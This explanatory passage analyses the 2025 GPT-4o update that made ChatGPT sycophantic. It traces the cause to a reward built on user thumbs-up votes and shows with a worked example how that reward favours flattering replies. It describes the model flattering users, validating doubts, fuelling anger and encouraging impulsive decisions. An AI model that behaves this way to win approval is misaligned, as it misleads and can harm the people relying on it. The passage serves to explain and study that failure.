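A misleading reward also made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic at a time when it had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update responsible on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which can favour agreeable replies. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed to the sycophancy, so the votes were probably not the only cause.

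The GPT-4o episode shows that a misleading reward is a separate problem from old replies. The model's reinforcement learning already used fresh samples. Fresh samples can correct a model that has drifted away from its log, but not a reward that scores the wrong reply higher.

Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user votes, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. The honest reply has the higher combined reward only if votes have less than 43% of the weight. Above that, more sampling only helps the model find flattering replies faster.

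New human judgements didn't expose the problem either. Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That test relied on votes, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it could have had the same bias as the reward. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well.

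OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when user tests look good.
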